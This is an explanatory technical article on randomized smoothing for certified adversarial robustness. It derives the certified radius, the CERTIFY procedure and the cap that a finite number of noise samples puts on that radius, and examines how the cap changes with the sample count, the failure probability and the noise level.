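# How the number of noise samples limits the certified radius in randomized smoothing

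## What does randomized smoothing prove, and why does it need random samples?

Randomized smoothing is a machine learning technique for proving that a classifier's answer stays the same when someone alters the input by a limited amount. A classifier is a program, here usually a neural network, that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input such as a photograph. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. A theorem guarantees that no alteration within a certain distance can change this label, and the distance is larger when the label wins by a wider margin. Because the noisy copies are only a random sample, the proof has a small chance of being wrong, and the number of copies limits the distance it can cover.

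Randomized smoothing addresses a weakness in deep image classifiers that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied, they could find tiny changes to correctly classified images that made the network mislabel them, though the images looked the same to a person. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random changes did far less damage. One network still labelled 51% of handwritten digits correctly after heavy random noise had made them hardly readable, but its accuracy fell to zero under changes about a sixteenth as large that the researchers had computed for that network.

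Current models still have this weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, using full access to its internals. They changed each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. In 38% of image pairs, the model then named the object they had chosen, confirmed that it was there and denied that the real object was.

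Researchers have broken most of the many proposed defenses against adversarial examples. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes one group that circumvented 13 published defenses and another that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. A defense that withstands known attacks may still fail against new ones. Certified defenses avoid this problem with a mathematical proof that no change to the input below a stated size alters the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. NIST lists randomized smoothing among three classes of mitigation that have held up, and notes that it reduces accuracy somewhat.

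### The theorem

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary model, the base classifier f, into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to x. This noise adds an independent random number to each coordinate of x (for an image, each colour value of each pixel), drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of that curve. The top-class probability p_A is the true probability that f returns its most common label on a noisy copy of x.

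The classifier f can give different labels to two nearly identical images if a decision boundary passes between them. The output of g depends on f's labels across a whole cloud of noisy points. Moving the input slightly shifts this cloud, but the old and new clouds still overlap heavily. A region of any shape that held 90% of the old cloud must therefore hold at least a certain share of the new one. This is why the only information the proof needs about f is p_A, and not its architecture or training.

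Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large that share is. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of this kind, and Li and colleagues had strengthened it, but both understated the safe distance. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues, in its simplest form, covers any input where p_A is above 1/2. For such an input, g returns the same label at every point closer to x than

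R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of squared changes over all coordinates. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ takes a probability and returns the corresponding z. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and the values grow without limit as the probability approaches 1.

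The proof is short when there are only two labels. For any alteration δ of length |δ|, the smoothed classifier keeps its label at x + δ if f still returns that label on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The proof uses only the fact that f returns the label with probability p_A on noisy copies of x. Among all possible f that fit this fact, it finds the one whose probability of returning the label falls furthest when the noise is centered at x + δ instead of x.

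We can find it by comparing the new cloud's density at each point with the old cloud's. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio of new density to old rises steadily in the direction of δ and stays constant along any flat surface perpendicular to δ. An f that loses as much as possible must assign its label to the points where this ratio is lowest, until those points hold a share p_A of the old cloud. These points fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Cohen and colleagues derive this step from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to test one statistical hypothesis against another.

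The rest is a calculation along one line. In the direction of δ the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the half-space holds a share p_A of the old cloud when its boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. Moving the centre towards the boundary by |δ| shortens that distance by |δ|. The worst f now returns the label with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ).

This exceeds 1/2 exactly when the quantity inside the outer brackets is positive, which means when |δ| is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

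Suppose that f returns "cat" on 90% of noisy copies of a photograph and that σ is 0.5. The certified radius is then 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A change of length 0.5 could lower the probability of "cat" to Φ(1.28 − 1), about 0.61, at worst, so "cat" is still the most likely class. At length 0.64, the probability could fall to 0.5, and the guarantee ends.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 0.64 allows a change of about 16 steps out of 255 in each of 100 colour values, or 5 steps in each of 1,000. These changes are small for a photograph. The attack on Qwen3-VL could change every colour value by 4 steps. On a 224 by 224 colour image, such a change can have a Euclidean length of about 6.1, far outside the radius in this example.

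With more than two labels, the full theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up, and gives the radius (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Since p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, replacing it with 1 − p_A gives the simpler formula, which never overstates the radius. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the two-probability radius can be positive even when p_A is below 1/2, which the simpler formula does not allow. Using the two-probability radius safely is harder because one must bound several probabilities at once and divide the allowed error among them. Cohen and colleagues kept the simpler formula because they found that most of the probability outside the top label usually goes to a single runner-up, so 1 − p_A is a fairly close estimate of p_B. Most later work does the same.

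Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius R is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger one from these probabilities alone. For any alteration longer than R, the half-space classifier is consistent with them, yet its smoothed version g changes its answer. For a particular f, however, g may keep its answer well beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional f for which g gives the same answer everywhere, while the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

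### From p_A to a vote

The formula requires p_A, the share of the noise cloud that lies inside the region where f returns the top label. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, because the network describes that region only indirectly, and finding out whether a point belongs to it means running the network on that point. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so checking just two values per coordinate would take 2 to the power 150,528 runs. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on predicting certified radii, gives the same reason for sampling: p_A has no closed form. Exact calculation is possible for some kinds of noise that take only a small number of values, but not for Gaussian noise.

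Sampling reduces the problem to estimating one probability. Each noisy copy either gets the label in question or does not, and the chance that it does is the same every time, so counting votes over n copies is like tossing a biased coin n times to estimate its bias. The statistical analysis does not depend on the dimension of the image or the size of the network.

However, the observed share of votes can't be used as p_A in the formula, because it is higher than the true p_A roughly half the time, and the formula then returns a larger radius than the theorem supports. The proof instead uses a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α, the failure probability. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001.

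Their procedure, CERTIFY, takes one input x and works as follows.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent label as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies, run f on each, and count the number k that receive the guessed label. The sampling budget n is 100,000 by default.
3. Compute the lower confidence bound on the probability of the guessed label from k, n and α.
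4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, which means returning neither a label nor a radius.

The copies in step 2 have to be new because the label with the most votes in a batch got there partly by luck, so its count in that batch tends to overstate its probability. A separate batch removes this bias. The guess needs few samples because f usually puts most of its probability on one label. A wrong guess does little harm because it almost always leads to an abstention. A label that is not g's answer has a true probability of at most 1/2, so a bound above 1/2 would be an overestimate, which happens with probability at most α.

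CERTIFY also abstains when no label has a majority of f's predictions under noise, or when the majority is too small to establish with n samples. To make this less common, Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images, since a network trained only on clean images may not recognise noisy ones.

Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a method from 1934. For each candidate value p of the unknown probability, the method considers the chance of getting k or more votes out of n. If that chance is α or less, p is too low to explain the votes and is discarded. The bound is the lowest remaining value. In practice, a program computes it as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, the form given in both *Double Down on Defense* (2026) and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026).

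In the cat example, suppose the network classifies exactly 90,000 of 100,000 copies as "cat". The lower bound is then about 0.897, and the certified radius is 0.63, only slightly less than 0.64, but certifying this one photograph takes 100,000 runs of the network. Even if the network classified every copy as "cat", the bound would stay below 1, so a finite sample limits how large the certified radius can be.

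Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the Clopper-Pearson bound is conservative. Only n + 1 vote counts are possible, so there are only n + 1 possible bounds, and for most values of p_A the chance of an overestimate is below α.

### What the confidence level covers

With α at 0.001, people describe a certificate as holding with 99.9% confidence. The only randomness behind that figure is the noise drawn in CERTIFY. If someone ran the procedure many times on the same photograph, on average at most one run in a thousand would issue a false certificate. As Voráček notes, this guarantee is for the procedure, not separately for an individual result once the votes are counted. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one should expect up to ten false certificates.

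The certificate is also about g, which users can only sample. Cohen and colleagues give a second procedure, PREDICT, which takes a vote among the samples and returns the leading label if its lead is statistically clear. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change g's label, but may be able to push that label's probability down to barely above 1/2, where PREDICT will often abstain. Users would then often get no answer, but would rarely get a wrong one.

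The 99.9% confidence does not cover whether the label is right. In their tests of PREDICT, Cohen and colleagues call a prediction "accurate" if it matches g and "correct" if it matches the true label. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 at every input. With σ at 0.5, the theorem certifies a radius of about 0.34 around every image, even though the classifier is useless. The paper adds that an image an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, in which case the radius protects the wrong label.

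Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified to at least r. Cohen and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 on 500 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It labelled 67% of the images correctly, and 49% were both correctly labelled and certified to a radius of at least 0.5.

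## What is the largest radius that n samples can certify?

CERTIFY returns a larger radius when more of the n copies receive the guessed label, so the largest radius it can return comes from a unanimous vote. In that case the Clopper-Pearson calculation takes one line. If the label's true probability is p, all n independent votes go to it with probability p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. The method discards every p for which p^n is at most α, and the lowest remaining value solves p^n = α:

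lower confidence bound = α^(1/n).

Putting this into the radius formula gives the radius cap:

σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The Beta form of the bound gives the same answer. With k = n, the distribution is Beta(n, 1), whose cumulative distribution function is x^n, so its α-quantile solves x^n = α.

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, α^(1/n) is 0.999931. Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is 3.81, so the largest certifiable Euclidean radius is 3.81σ. This is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1.

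The lower bound allows f to mislabel up to 6.9 of every 100,000 noisy copies. At that error rate, a batch of 100,000 copies would have no errors about once in a thousand tries. CERTIFY allows a one in a thousand chance of a false certificate, so a batch with no errors rules out higher error rates but not this one. In general, the lower bound is about ln(1/α)/n below 1.

The theorem covers the worst case, in which these possible errors all lie in one half-space in the direction of the attack. A half-space that contains 6.9 parts in 100,000 of the noise distribution begins 3.81σ from x. A change of that length toward the half-space would move the input to the boundary, where the label's probability falls to 1/2.

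Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, ran the standard procedure on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples. Certified accuracy was 47% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1, because the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this σ is 0.95. Cohen and colleagues saw the same sudden drop in their curves and attributed it to a "hard upper limit" on the radius, reached when all n samples get the same label.

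### A capped radius does not mean limited robustness

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the cap with "the most favorable situation", a classifier f that returns the same label for every input. No change to the input, however large, can alter the output of g. Here p_A is exactly 1, and the theorem would give an infinite radius if p_A were known. CERTIFY relies only on the sampled votes, so it returns 3.81σ.

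The procedure cannot safely certify a larger radius, because other classifiers can produce the same votes. Suppose f labels an image "cat" but switches to "dog" beyond a flat boundary 3.9σ away. About 4.8 in 100,000 noisy copies fall beyond that boundary, so about 0.8% of batches of 100,000 contain no "dog" votes and give the same votes as the constant classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-label classifier with a flat boundary leaves it unchanged, so moving the image slightly more than 3.9σ toward the boundary changes the answer of g. A procedure that certified 4σ after every unanimous vote would therefore issue a false certificate for this classifier in 0.8% of runs, eight times the allowed rate.

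An input that regularly reaches the cap usually has a p_A well above 0.999931. For the vote to be unanimous in half of all runs, f can mislabel at most about 7 noisy copies in a million. With that p_A, the theorem would support a radius of about 4.35σ, so the finite sample reduces this input's certified radius by more than half a σ.

Smoothed classifiers are often robust beyond their certified radius. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, allowing alterations longer than each image's certified radius R. They changed the label of 17% of images with alterations of length up to 1.5R, and of 53% with lengths up to 2R. A failed attack does not prove that no such alteration exists, but the results suggest that the true robust radius is well above R for many images.

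### No fixed rule can do better

Cohen and colleagues wrote that α^(1/n) was, "to our knowledge", the tightest lower bound. Voráček states the stronger result that Clopper-Pearson intervals are the shortest possible among methods that use no randomness beyond the votes. The proof for unanimous votes is short.

A fixed rule turns n votes into a lower bound on p_A and always gives the same bound for the same votes. It is valid if, whatever the true p_A is, it overestimates p_A with probability at most α. No valid fixed rule can return a bound q larger than α^(1/n) after a unanimous vote. If one did, it would overestimate p_A too often for a classifier whose true p_A lies between α^(1/n) and q. That classifier's votes are unanimous with probability p_A^n, which is greater than α, and the rule would return q, which is too high, every time they were.

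Voráček gives an example with n = 2 and α = 0.05. If both votes go to the label, the lower bound on its probability is √0.05, or about 0.224. Returning 0.35 instead would break the 5% limit on errors. If the true probability were 0.3, both votes would go to the label 9% of the time, and the bound would be too high each time.

The proof depends only on what the rule does after a unanimous vote, so a rule can't raise the cap by being more cautious after other votes, for instance by abstaining whenever a single copy gets a different label. Using the order of the votes doesn't raise the cap either, since a unanimous vote has only one order.

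The same argument covers procedures that compute a radius directly from the votes without estimating p_A. If such a procedure returned a radius R above the cap after a unanimous vote, it would fail on a classifier with a flat boundary at a distance between the cap and R, like the cat and dog classifier above. The votes would be unanimous with probability above α, and each of those certificates would be false.

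The proof has four premises, and a method that drops one of them may be able to exceed the cap:

- The votes are independent yes-or-no outcomes with the same probability. This requires that f doesn't change its behaviour between calls. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and the other label from then on. CERTIFY would see only the first label and would issue a false certificate.
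- The bound must be valid for every possible value of p_A. Someone who assumed in advance that p_A was close to 1 could return a higher bound, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.
- The rule adds no randomness of its own, so the same votes always give the same bound. This has a cost. When the true p_A is above α^(1/n), the Clopper-Pearson bound can never overestimate it, and the permitted 0.1% chance of error goes unused.
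- The radius depends on f only through p_A. Other facts about f, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change, might support a larger radius from the same votes.

The cap would fall if CERTIFY also estimated the runner-up's probability p_B, because α would then be divided among several bounds. If each bound gets a share α′, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of α′^(1/n) on p_A and an upper bound of 1 − α′^(1/n) on p_B. The two-probability formula then reduces to σ·Φ⁻¹(α′^(1/n)), which is the cap with a smaller α. Dividing 0.001 equally among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet lowers the cap at 100,000 samples from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Delattre and colleagues reduce this loss by grouping unlikely classes together, but their method uses at least three groups, so its cap is at most 3.77σ.

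### How other valid bounds compare

Many other lower confidence bounds are valid, but the proof shows that no fixed bound can return more than 0.999931 after 100,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001, and some return much less. Delattre and colleagues list two common alternatives, Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound. Researchers use these when f returns a score between 0 and 1 for each label instead of a single vote, because Clopper-Pearson only works for yes-or-no outcomes. Both are also valid for votes, so we can compare all three on the same data.

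Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound equal to the observed share of votes minus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). With α = 0.001 and 100,000 unanimous votes, the margin is √(6.908/200,000), or 0.00588, so the lower bound is 0.99412 and the radius is 2.52σ. For σ = 0.5, Voráček and Hein report that a unanimous vote gives a radius of 1.26 with Hoeffding's inequality and 1.9 with Clopper-Pearson.

Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever the votes are, so it has to be wide enough for a label that wins half the copies, where the count varies most from one batch to the next. It is therefore wider than necessary when p_A is close to 1 and the count varies much less. Hoeffding's margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the gap between 1 and the Clopper-Pearson bound after a unanimous vote shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Clopper-Pearson reaches 2.52σ with fewer than 1,200 unanimous votes.

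The empirical Bernstein bound sets its margin using the sample variance, v. Maurer and Pontil (2009) improved the constants for bounds of this type in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the margin as √(2v·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)). When the votes are unanimous, v = 0 and only the second term remains. At α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the margin is 0.000177, the lower bound is 0.999823 and the radius is 3.57σ.

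This margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it is still about 2.6 times the shortfall of the exact bound. Most of the difference comes from the factor 7/3. The rest comes from the 2 inside the logarithm, which appears because the method must bound both the variance and the mean and divides α between them.

| Method, after 100,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
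|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| Two-probability radius, three groups | 0.999920 | 3.77σ |
| Two-probability radius, 1,000 classes | 0.999862 | 3.64σ |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.999823 | 3.57σ |
| Hoeffding | 0.994123 | 2.52σ |

Passing the wrong error level to the software can also lower the cap. Cohen and colleagues compute the Clopper-Pearson bound with a standard statistics function that returns a two-sided interval, which splits the error between the lower and upper ends. They need only the lower end, so they pass the function 2α. Passing α would still give a valid bound, but it would lower the cap to 3.79σ.

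### When the noise is not what the proof assumes

The derivation assumes that the noise values are independent draws from an exact Gaussian distribution, which computers only approximate. A pseudo-random number generator produces numbers from a fixed formula, another step converts them into Gaussian values, and the computer rounds every result to a limited number of digits. Researchers have shown that both the generator and the rounding can lead to false certificates, though their examples involve deliberate tampering or specially built classifiers.

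Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with the default random number generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, 10,000 samples and α = 0.001. Their most damaging change made all the noise positive by altering the bit that sets each value's sign. Among images that kept the same predicted label, 18% received a radius more than twice the one computed with untampered noise, and the largest increase was 81-fold. NIST's test suite for random number generators did not detect the tampering at the suite's default settings.

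Bad noise can change the votes, but CERTIFY still computes the radius from at most 10,000 of them, which limits it to 0.80 at this noise level. The image with the 81-fold increase must therefore have had a correct radius below 0.01, which makes the increase less dramatic than it sounds. The danger is that bad noise can give an image with almost no protection a certified radius near 0.80.

Voráček and Hein showed that rounding can cause the same problem even when nobody tampers with the noise. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, the result can still contain information about the original value. They built a classifier for a single pixel that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the input exactly. With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of a pixel with value 210/255 passed this check all 100,000 times. Noisy copies of a pixel with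 value 0 passed only 46% of the time, so g gives the two pixels different labels. The pixels are 0.82 apart, yet CERTIFY gives the first one a radius of 1.9, which is the cap.

The effect is stronger for whole images. Voráček and Hein applied the same check to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 1. The votes were unanimous and the certified radius was 3.81. They then raised 512 randomly chosen colour values by 1/255 each, a change of length less than 0.09. The label's probability fell to 0.2 or less, below the required 1/2.

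Voráček and Hein trace these false certificates to a loss of overlap between noise clouds, rather than to the rounded draws not being exactly Gaussian. The theorem relies on a large overlap between the clouds around two nearby images, but after rounding, the clouds can have almost no points in common. For a typical CIFAR-10 image and a suitably chosen neighbour that differs by at most 2 steps in any colour value, Voráček and Hein estimate a probability of at most about 2 in 10 million that a noisy copy of one could also be a noisy copy of the other. A classifier that can tell the two clouds apart may treat the images completely differently, so 100,000 votes around one image carry almost no information about the other.

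Rounding can also invalidate certificates that don't use sampling. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that finds adversarial examples inside the certified radius of linear classifiers, even though the distance to a linear classifier's boundary has an exact formula.

Voráček and Hein also propose a fix. They round each noisy pixel to a whole step on the 0 to 255 scale, extended at both ends to make room for the noise, before passing it to f. They draw the rounded values directly, using only fair coin tosses for randomness. With this change, the single-pixel example gets a radius of 0.6, less than the distance of 0.82 to the pixel with the other label. When they reused the same noise for every image, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. On an ordinary network, certified accuracy at every radius they report stayed within 0.4 percentage points of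 the standard procedure's. Existing results for ordinary classifiers are therefore probably close to correct, but the standard procedure does not protect against a supplier who builds a classifier to exploit rounding.

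## How does the cap change with more samples, a different α or more noise?

A user of CERTIFY can choose the number of noise samples n, the failure probability α and the noise level σ. The radius cap, σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), is proportional to σ, rises very slowly with n and hardly depends on α when n is large.

### More samples

With α = 0.001, the cap for each budget is as follows.

| Sampling budget n | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Radius cap |
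|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1 million | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |
| 10 million | 0.99999931 | 4.83σ |

Going from 100 to 1,000 samples adds 0.96σ to the cap, but going from 1 million to 10 million adds only 0.48σ. Doubling the usual 100,000 adds 0.17σ. Saremi and Srivastava (2020), in *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities*, give a more extreme case: 10 billion samples, with α relaxed to 0.1, reach only 6.23σ. (They print the exponent in the formula as −n instead of 1/n, but their figures are correct.)

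Fewer than 10 samples cannot certify any radius at α = 0.001. Even with nine samples, a label whose probability is exactly 1/2 wins every vote with probability 1/512, or about 0.002, which is greater than α.

The formula also gives the number of samples needed to certify a radius r. A unanimous vote is enough if a label with probability Φ(r/σ) would win all n votes with probability at most α. The smallest such n is ln α / ln Φ(r/σ), rounded up. The last column of the next table converts n into computing time, using the 110 seconds that Cohen and colleagues needed to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 samples.

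| Radius | Samples needed at α = 0.001 | Time for one ImageNet photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 0.04 seconds |
| 2σ | 301 | 0.3 seconds |
| 3σ | 5,114 | 6 seconds |
| 4σ | about 218,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5σ | 24 million | 7 hours |
| 6σ | 7 billion | 89 days |

Cohen and colleagues wrote that certifying 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 10^5 samples. This is right only in order of magnitude, since the exact number is more than twice as large. After 100,000 unanimous votes, a radius of 4σ holds with only 95.8% confidence. The rounded figure also appears in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020), which puts the largest achievable radius at around 4σ.

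These sample counts are for the best case, where every vote agrees. More samples can't raise an input's certified radius above σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), so an input with a p_A of 0.999 never gets more than 3.09σ.

### Why the cost grows so fast

The shape of the bell curve explains the second table. To certify a radius r, the gap between 1 and the lower bound, about ln(1/α)/n, must be no larger than the share of the noise beyond a flat boundary at distance r, which is 1 − Φ(z), where z = r/σ.

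For large z, this tail has a simple approximation. The density of the standard normal distribution at z is exp(−z²/2)/√(2π). Just beyond z, the density falls off almost like an exponential curve with rate z, and the area under such a curve is its starting height divided by its rate. The tail is therefore about exp(−z²/2)/(z·√(2π)). Setting it equal to ln(1/α)/n and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(1/α)·√(2π)·(r/σ)·exp(r²/(2σ²)).

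The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the square of the radius. Raising the radius from 4σ to 5σ increases the exponent r²/(2σ²) from 8 to 12.5, which multiplies the number of samples by 90, and the factor r/σ adds another 25%. The exact increase is 110-fold.

The approximation overstates the tail probability, so it underestimates the number of samples needed. At a radius of 3σ it gives 4,676 samples instead of 5,114, an error of 9%. The error falls to 5% at 4σ and below 3% at 6σ. At 1σ the approximation gives 29 samples instead of 40, so it is not useful for small radii.

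Solving for the radius instead shows how slowly the cap rises. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

(r/σ)² ≈ 2·ln n − 2·ln(r/σ) − ln(2π) − 2·ln ln(1/α).

Only the first term grows quickly with n, so the cap grows roughly like σ·√(2·ln n). This expression overstates the cap itself, giving 4.80σ for 100,000 samples when the true cap is 3.81σ. Including the other three terms subtracts about 8.4 from 2·ln n = 23.0 under the square root, and the formula then gives 3.83σ.

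### A different failure probability

The lower bound α^(1/n) equals exp(−ln(1/α)/n), so α and n affect the cap only through the ratio n/ln(1/α). Reducing α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles ln(1/α), which has the same effect as halving the number of samples. At n = 100,000, the cap is 3.91σ for α = 0.01, 3.81σ for α = 0.001 and 3.64σ for α = 10⁻⁶.

Lowering α therefore makes certificates much more reliable while reducing the cap only slightly, and accepting less reliable certificates raises it very little. Cohen and colleagues varied α for a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, and found that certified accuracy was "not very sensitive" to it.

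α affects the cap more when n is small. At n = 100, lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ reduces the cap by a quarter, from 1.50σ to 1.13σ. At n = 100,000, the same change reduces it by 5%.

### A guarantee for many inputs at once

If each of 10,000 certificates had an independent 0.001 probability of being false, ten would be false on average, and the probability of at least one false certificate would be 99.995%.

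Someone who needs all 10,000 certificates to hold at once can use a smaller α for each input. The chance that at least one certificate is false is at most the sum of the individual chances, so α = 10⁻⁷ per input gives a joint failure probability of at most 0.001. At 100,000 samples, this lowers the cap from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Keeping the cap at 3.81σ takes 7/3 as many samples, about 233,000 per input. The bound on the joint failure probability doesn't require the failures to be independent, so it still holds if every image is certified with the same batch of noise, as Voráček and Hein did to save time.

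Certified accuracy doesn't need this correction, because it depends on how many certificates are true, not on which ones. Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true certified accuracy at a given radius by bounding how many of the m test inputs could have received a false certificate by chance. The bound holds with probability 1 − ρ, assuming fresh noise for each input. For 500 images with α = ρ = 0.001, a measured accuracy of 49% gives a lower bound of 48.0%. For 10,000 images, the bound is only about 0.2 percentage points below the measured accuracy. Cohen and colleagues call the difference negligible and report the uncorrected figure, as does most later work.

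A joint guarantee matters more when one output consists of many predictions, as in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel and a user may need all the certified labels to be right. One way to get this guarantee is to run CERTIFY on each of N pixels with α/N. For a million pixels, α falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹, and a unanimous vote then needs three times as many samples for the same radius. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) rejects this approach because it requires far too much computation, but the cap alone does not support such a strong conclusion.

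Pixels with divided votes, such as those on the edge between two objects, are the larger problem. They may need very many samples to certify at all, and this simple method abstains on the whole image if it abstains on a single pixel. Fischer and colleagues instead fix a threshold τ in advance, certify the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(τ) for every pixel whose top-class probability is provably above τ, and abstain on the others.

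The cap then limits τ. With 100 samples and a million pixels, τ can be at most 0.81, which limits the radius to 0.89σ instead of 1.50σ. With 100,000 samples, the radius can be at most 3.53σ.

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) describes two ways of correcting for many simultaneous certificates. The Bonferroni correction tests each of the N certificates at α/N. Holm's method, which the paper calls strictly better, tests the certificate with the strongest evidence at α/N, the next at α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. Holm's method can certify more pixels than Bonferroni, but it doesn't raise the cap, because even when the strongest evidence is a unanimous vote, it must still pass the first test at α/N.

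### More noise

Doubling σ doubles the cap without any extra samples. To certify a radius r at all, the noise level must be at least

σ = r/Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

Certifying r = 3 at α = 0.001 requires a σ of at least 0.69 with a million samples, 0.79 with 100,000, 0.94 with 10,000, 1.22 with 1,000 and 2.00 with 100. Saremi and Srivastava give a rounded version of the rule, σ ≥ r/4, which assumes enough samples for a cap of 4σ.

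The rule reveals a mistake in Cohen and colleagues' summary table for ImageNet, which lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for a radius of 2, with a certified accuracy of 19%. They used 100,000 samples, so the cap at σ = 0.5 is 1.91 and the certified accuracy at radius 2 must be zero. The detailed results in their appendix confirm this, giving 0% for σ = 0.5 and 19% for σ = 1. The table should therefore list σ = 1 and give the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images as 44% instead of 57%.

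Increasing σ raises the cap but lowers accuracy, because stronger noise hides more of the image, so f mislabels more noisy copies and p_A falls. A smaller sampling budget lowers the cap at a given σ, so the user needs a larger σ to reach the same target radius and loses accuracy as a result.

Mohapatra and colleagues trained and certified CIFAR-10 classifiers at seven noise levels. The mean certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero, rose from 0.28 at σ = 0.12 to 0.51 at σ = 0.5, then fell to 0.32 at σ = 3. Among correctly classified images alone, the mean kept rising, from 0.34 to 1.80. At σ = 3 the cap for 100,000 samples is 11.4, so the classifier's errors limit the radius far more than the number of samples does.

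Accuracy also varied by class. At σ = 0.12, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of cats and 92% of cars correctly. At σ = 1, it correctly labelled 22% of cats and 68% of ships, the best class.

### What the cap means for an image

With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, the certified radius is capped at a Euclidean distance of 3.81. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over all 150,528 colour values can shift each one by about 2.5 steps out of 255. An attacker who concentrates the change can move 14 colour values from the lowest to the highest value without exceeding the radius.

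With 7 billion samples, the even change would still reach only 3.9 steps. Covering the 4 steps of the attack on Qwen3-VL at σ = 1 would take about 12 billion unanimous votes. With 100,000 votes, σ would have to be at least 1.6.

Saremi and Srivastava see the cap as a basic limitation in high dimensions, where nearly all Gaussian noise has a length close to σ·√d, with d the number of coordinates. For this image that length is 388σ, about a hundred times the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. The gap widens for larger images because the length of the noise grows with the number of pixels while the cap stays the same.

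Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images also tolerate more noise. Suppose a smoothed classifier works on 112 by 112 pixel images with σ = 0.5. It can classify 224 by 224 images if we first average each 2 by 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so the classifier tolerates σ = 1 on the larger images and its certified radius doubles. The larger image has four times as many colour values, which doubles the length of a change that alters every value by the same amount, so the guarantee per colour value stays the same. Saremi and Srivastava reply that averaging pixels also discards detail and lowers accuracy.

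## How much radius does a small budget cost when some noisy copies are misclassified?

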